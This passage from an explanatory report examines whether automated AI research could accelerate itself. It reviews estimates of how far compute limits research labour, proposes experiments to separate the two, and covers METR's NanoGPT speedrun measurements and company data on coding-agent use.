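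The two versions gave opposite answers. With compute measured in operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. The other version measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Such experiments took more compute as models grew, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but zero is well within the estimate's margin of error. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

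Whitfill and Wu prefer the second version, but their data can't show whether it is right. They did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was a fixed multiple of training compute. This assumption nearly fixes the number of large experiments, which makes it hard to learn how companies would have changed that number.

Davidson expects compute to be a weaker constraint than the economic estimates suggest. Most of those estimates describe effects within a few years, and companies can reorganise their work over longer periods. The ratio of labour to capital often changes by only about a factor of two in these studies, while automation could increase research labour by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of faster or more capable ones.

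He also doubts that research needs experiments close in size to the largest models. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell substantially, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection. But total compute was growing throughout, so it doesn't show that progress would continue with fixed hardware.

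Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and therefore that compute would not block the early stages of an explosion. But the table shows that with 1,000 times as much labour, the pace would be three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

In a comment on Davidson's post, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticises the CES calculation for assuming that labour and compute are equally important today, although compute has grown much faster than labour. The equation is also symmetric, so it limits the gains from extra compute as well as those from extra labour. If a company had the same staff but only an abacus for its calculations, a ρ of −0.4 would imply that modern chips could speed up its research at most sixfold, which is absurd. Either ρ is closer to zero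 or the equation does not hold over such a wide range.

### Experiments instead of longer time series

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical work on historical data will add little, because compute, staff and efficiency all grew together. They propose experiments that would separate them:

- Researchers could receive randomly assigned compute budgets, which would show how much their progress depends on compute. This addresses the gap in the vision estimate most directly.
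- Tests of new methods on both small and large models would show whether cheap experiments can replace expensive ones.
- Training old and new methods on the same data would show how much of the measured progress comes from better data. If the share is large, making algorithms more efficient may contribute less to a software intelligence explosion than the historical rates suggest.

Gundlach and colleagues have already run an experiment of the second kind, comparing LSTMs and transformers. Their results suggest that some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at large scale, which makes small experiments a less reliable substitute for large ones. Testing this on the largest models would cost as much as training them, so few organisations could do it.

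### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues analyze the problem using two feedback loops. In the first, the efficiency already achieved affects how hard it is to find the next improvement. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then speed up the search for further improvements. The strength of the second loop is the product of its two steps. If 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 0.8%, and 1% higher capabilities increase the flow of improvements by 0.7%, its strength is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Acceleration sustains itself if the two loops' strengths sum to more than 1, so in this example the first loop would have to contribute more than 0.44.

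In a rough calibration, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI tools speed up engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, research productivity doubles every eight points, rather than every five at 15%.

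This puts the feedback below the threshold for now. But the 9% figure is an average that depends on reported speed-ups for engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the effect is growing. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their approach has an important advantage over the estimates from the four fields, because it looks at the effect of AI systems on AI research instead of inferring it from the productivity of human authors.

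METR has also measured research effort more directly in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model both suggested about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain. At that rate, the whole speed-up took roughly 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, but hours of work measure effort much better than a count of authors does. Separate figures for early and late improvements could show how quickly progress became harder.

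METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. According to The Decoder, AI agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples and may take only the low-hanging ones. If so, early gains could be a poor guide to how much the agent would help with the harder improvements that remain.

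The measures that AI companies publish about themselves mostly describe activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic attributes 80% of its code to its model Claude and reports an eightfold rise in code output per person. Eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research, because some of the extra code may add little and people still have to check it and wait for experiments.

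OpenAI's chart of spending on coding agents has the same limitation. The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August (Willison, 2026). Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to a new model. The chart shows that researchers use the agents heavily, but not how much faster they find better algorithms.

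Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish figures that would help answer that question. The most useful would be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the company, the split of research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems, and the share of technical advances that comes from AI. The first two would replace the assumed growth rates and compute share in the calculations above. The third would come closer to measuring AI's contribution to research than counting lines of code does.
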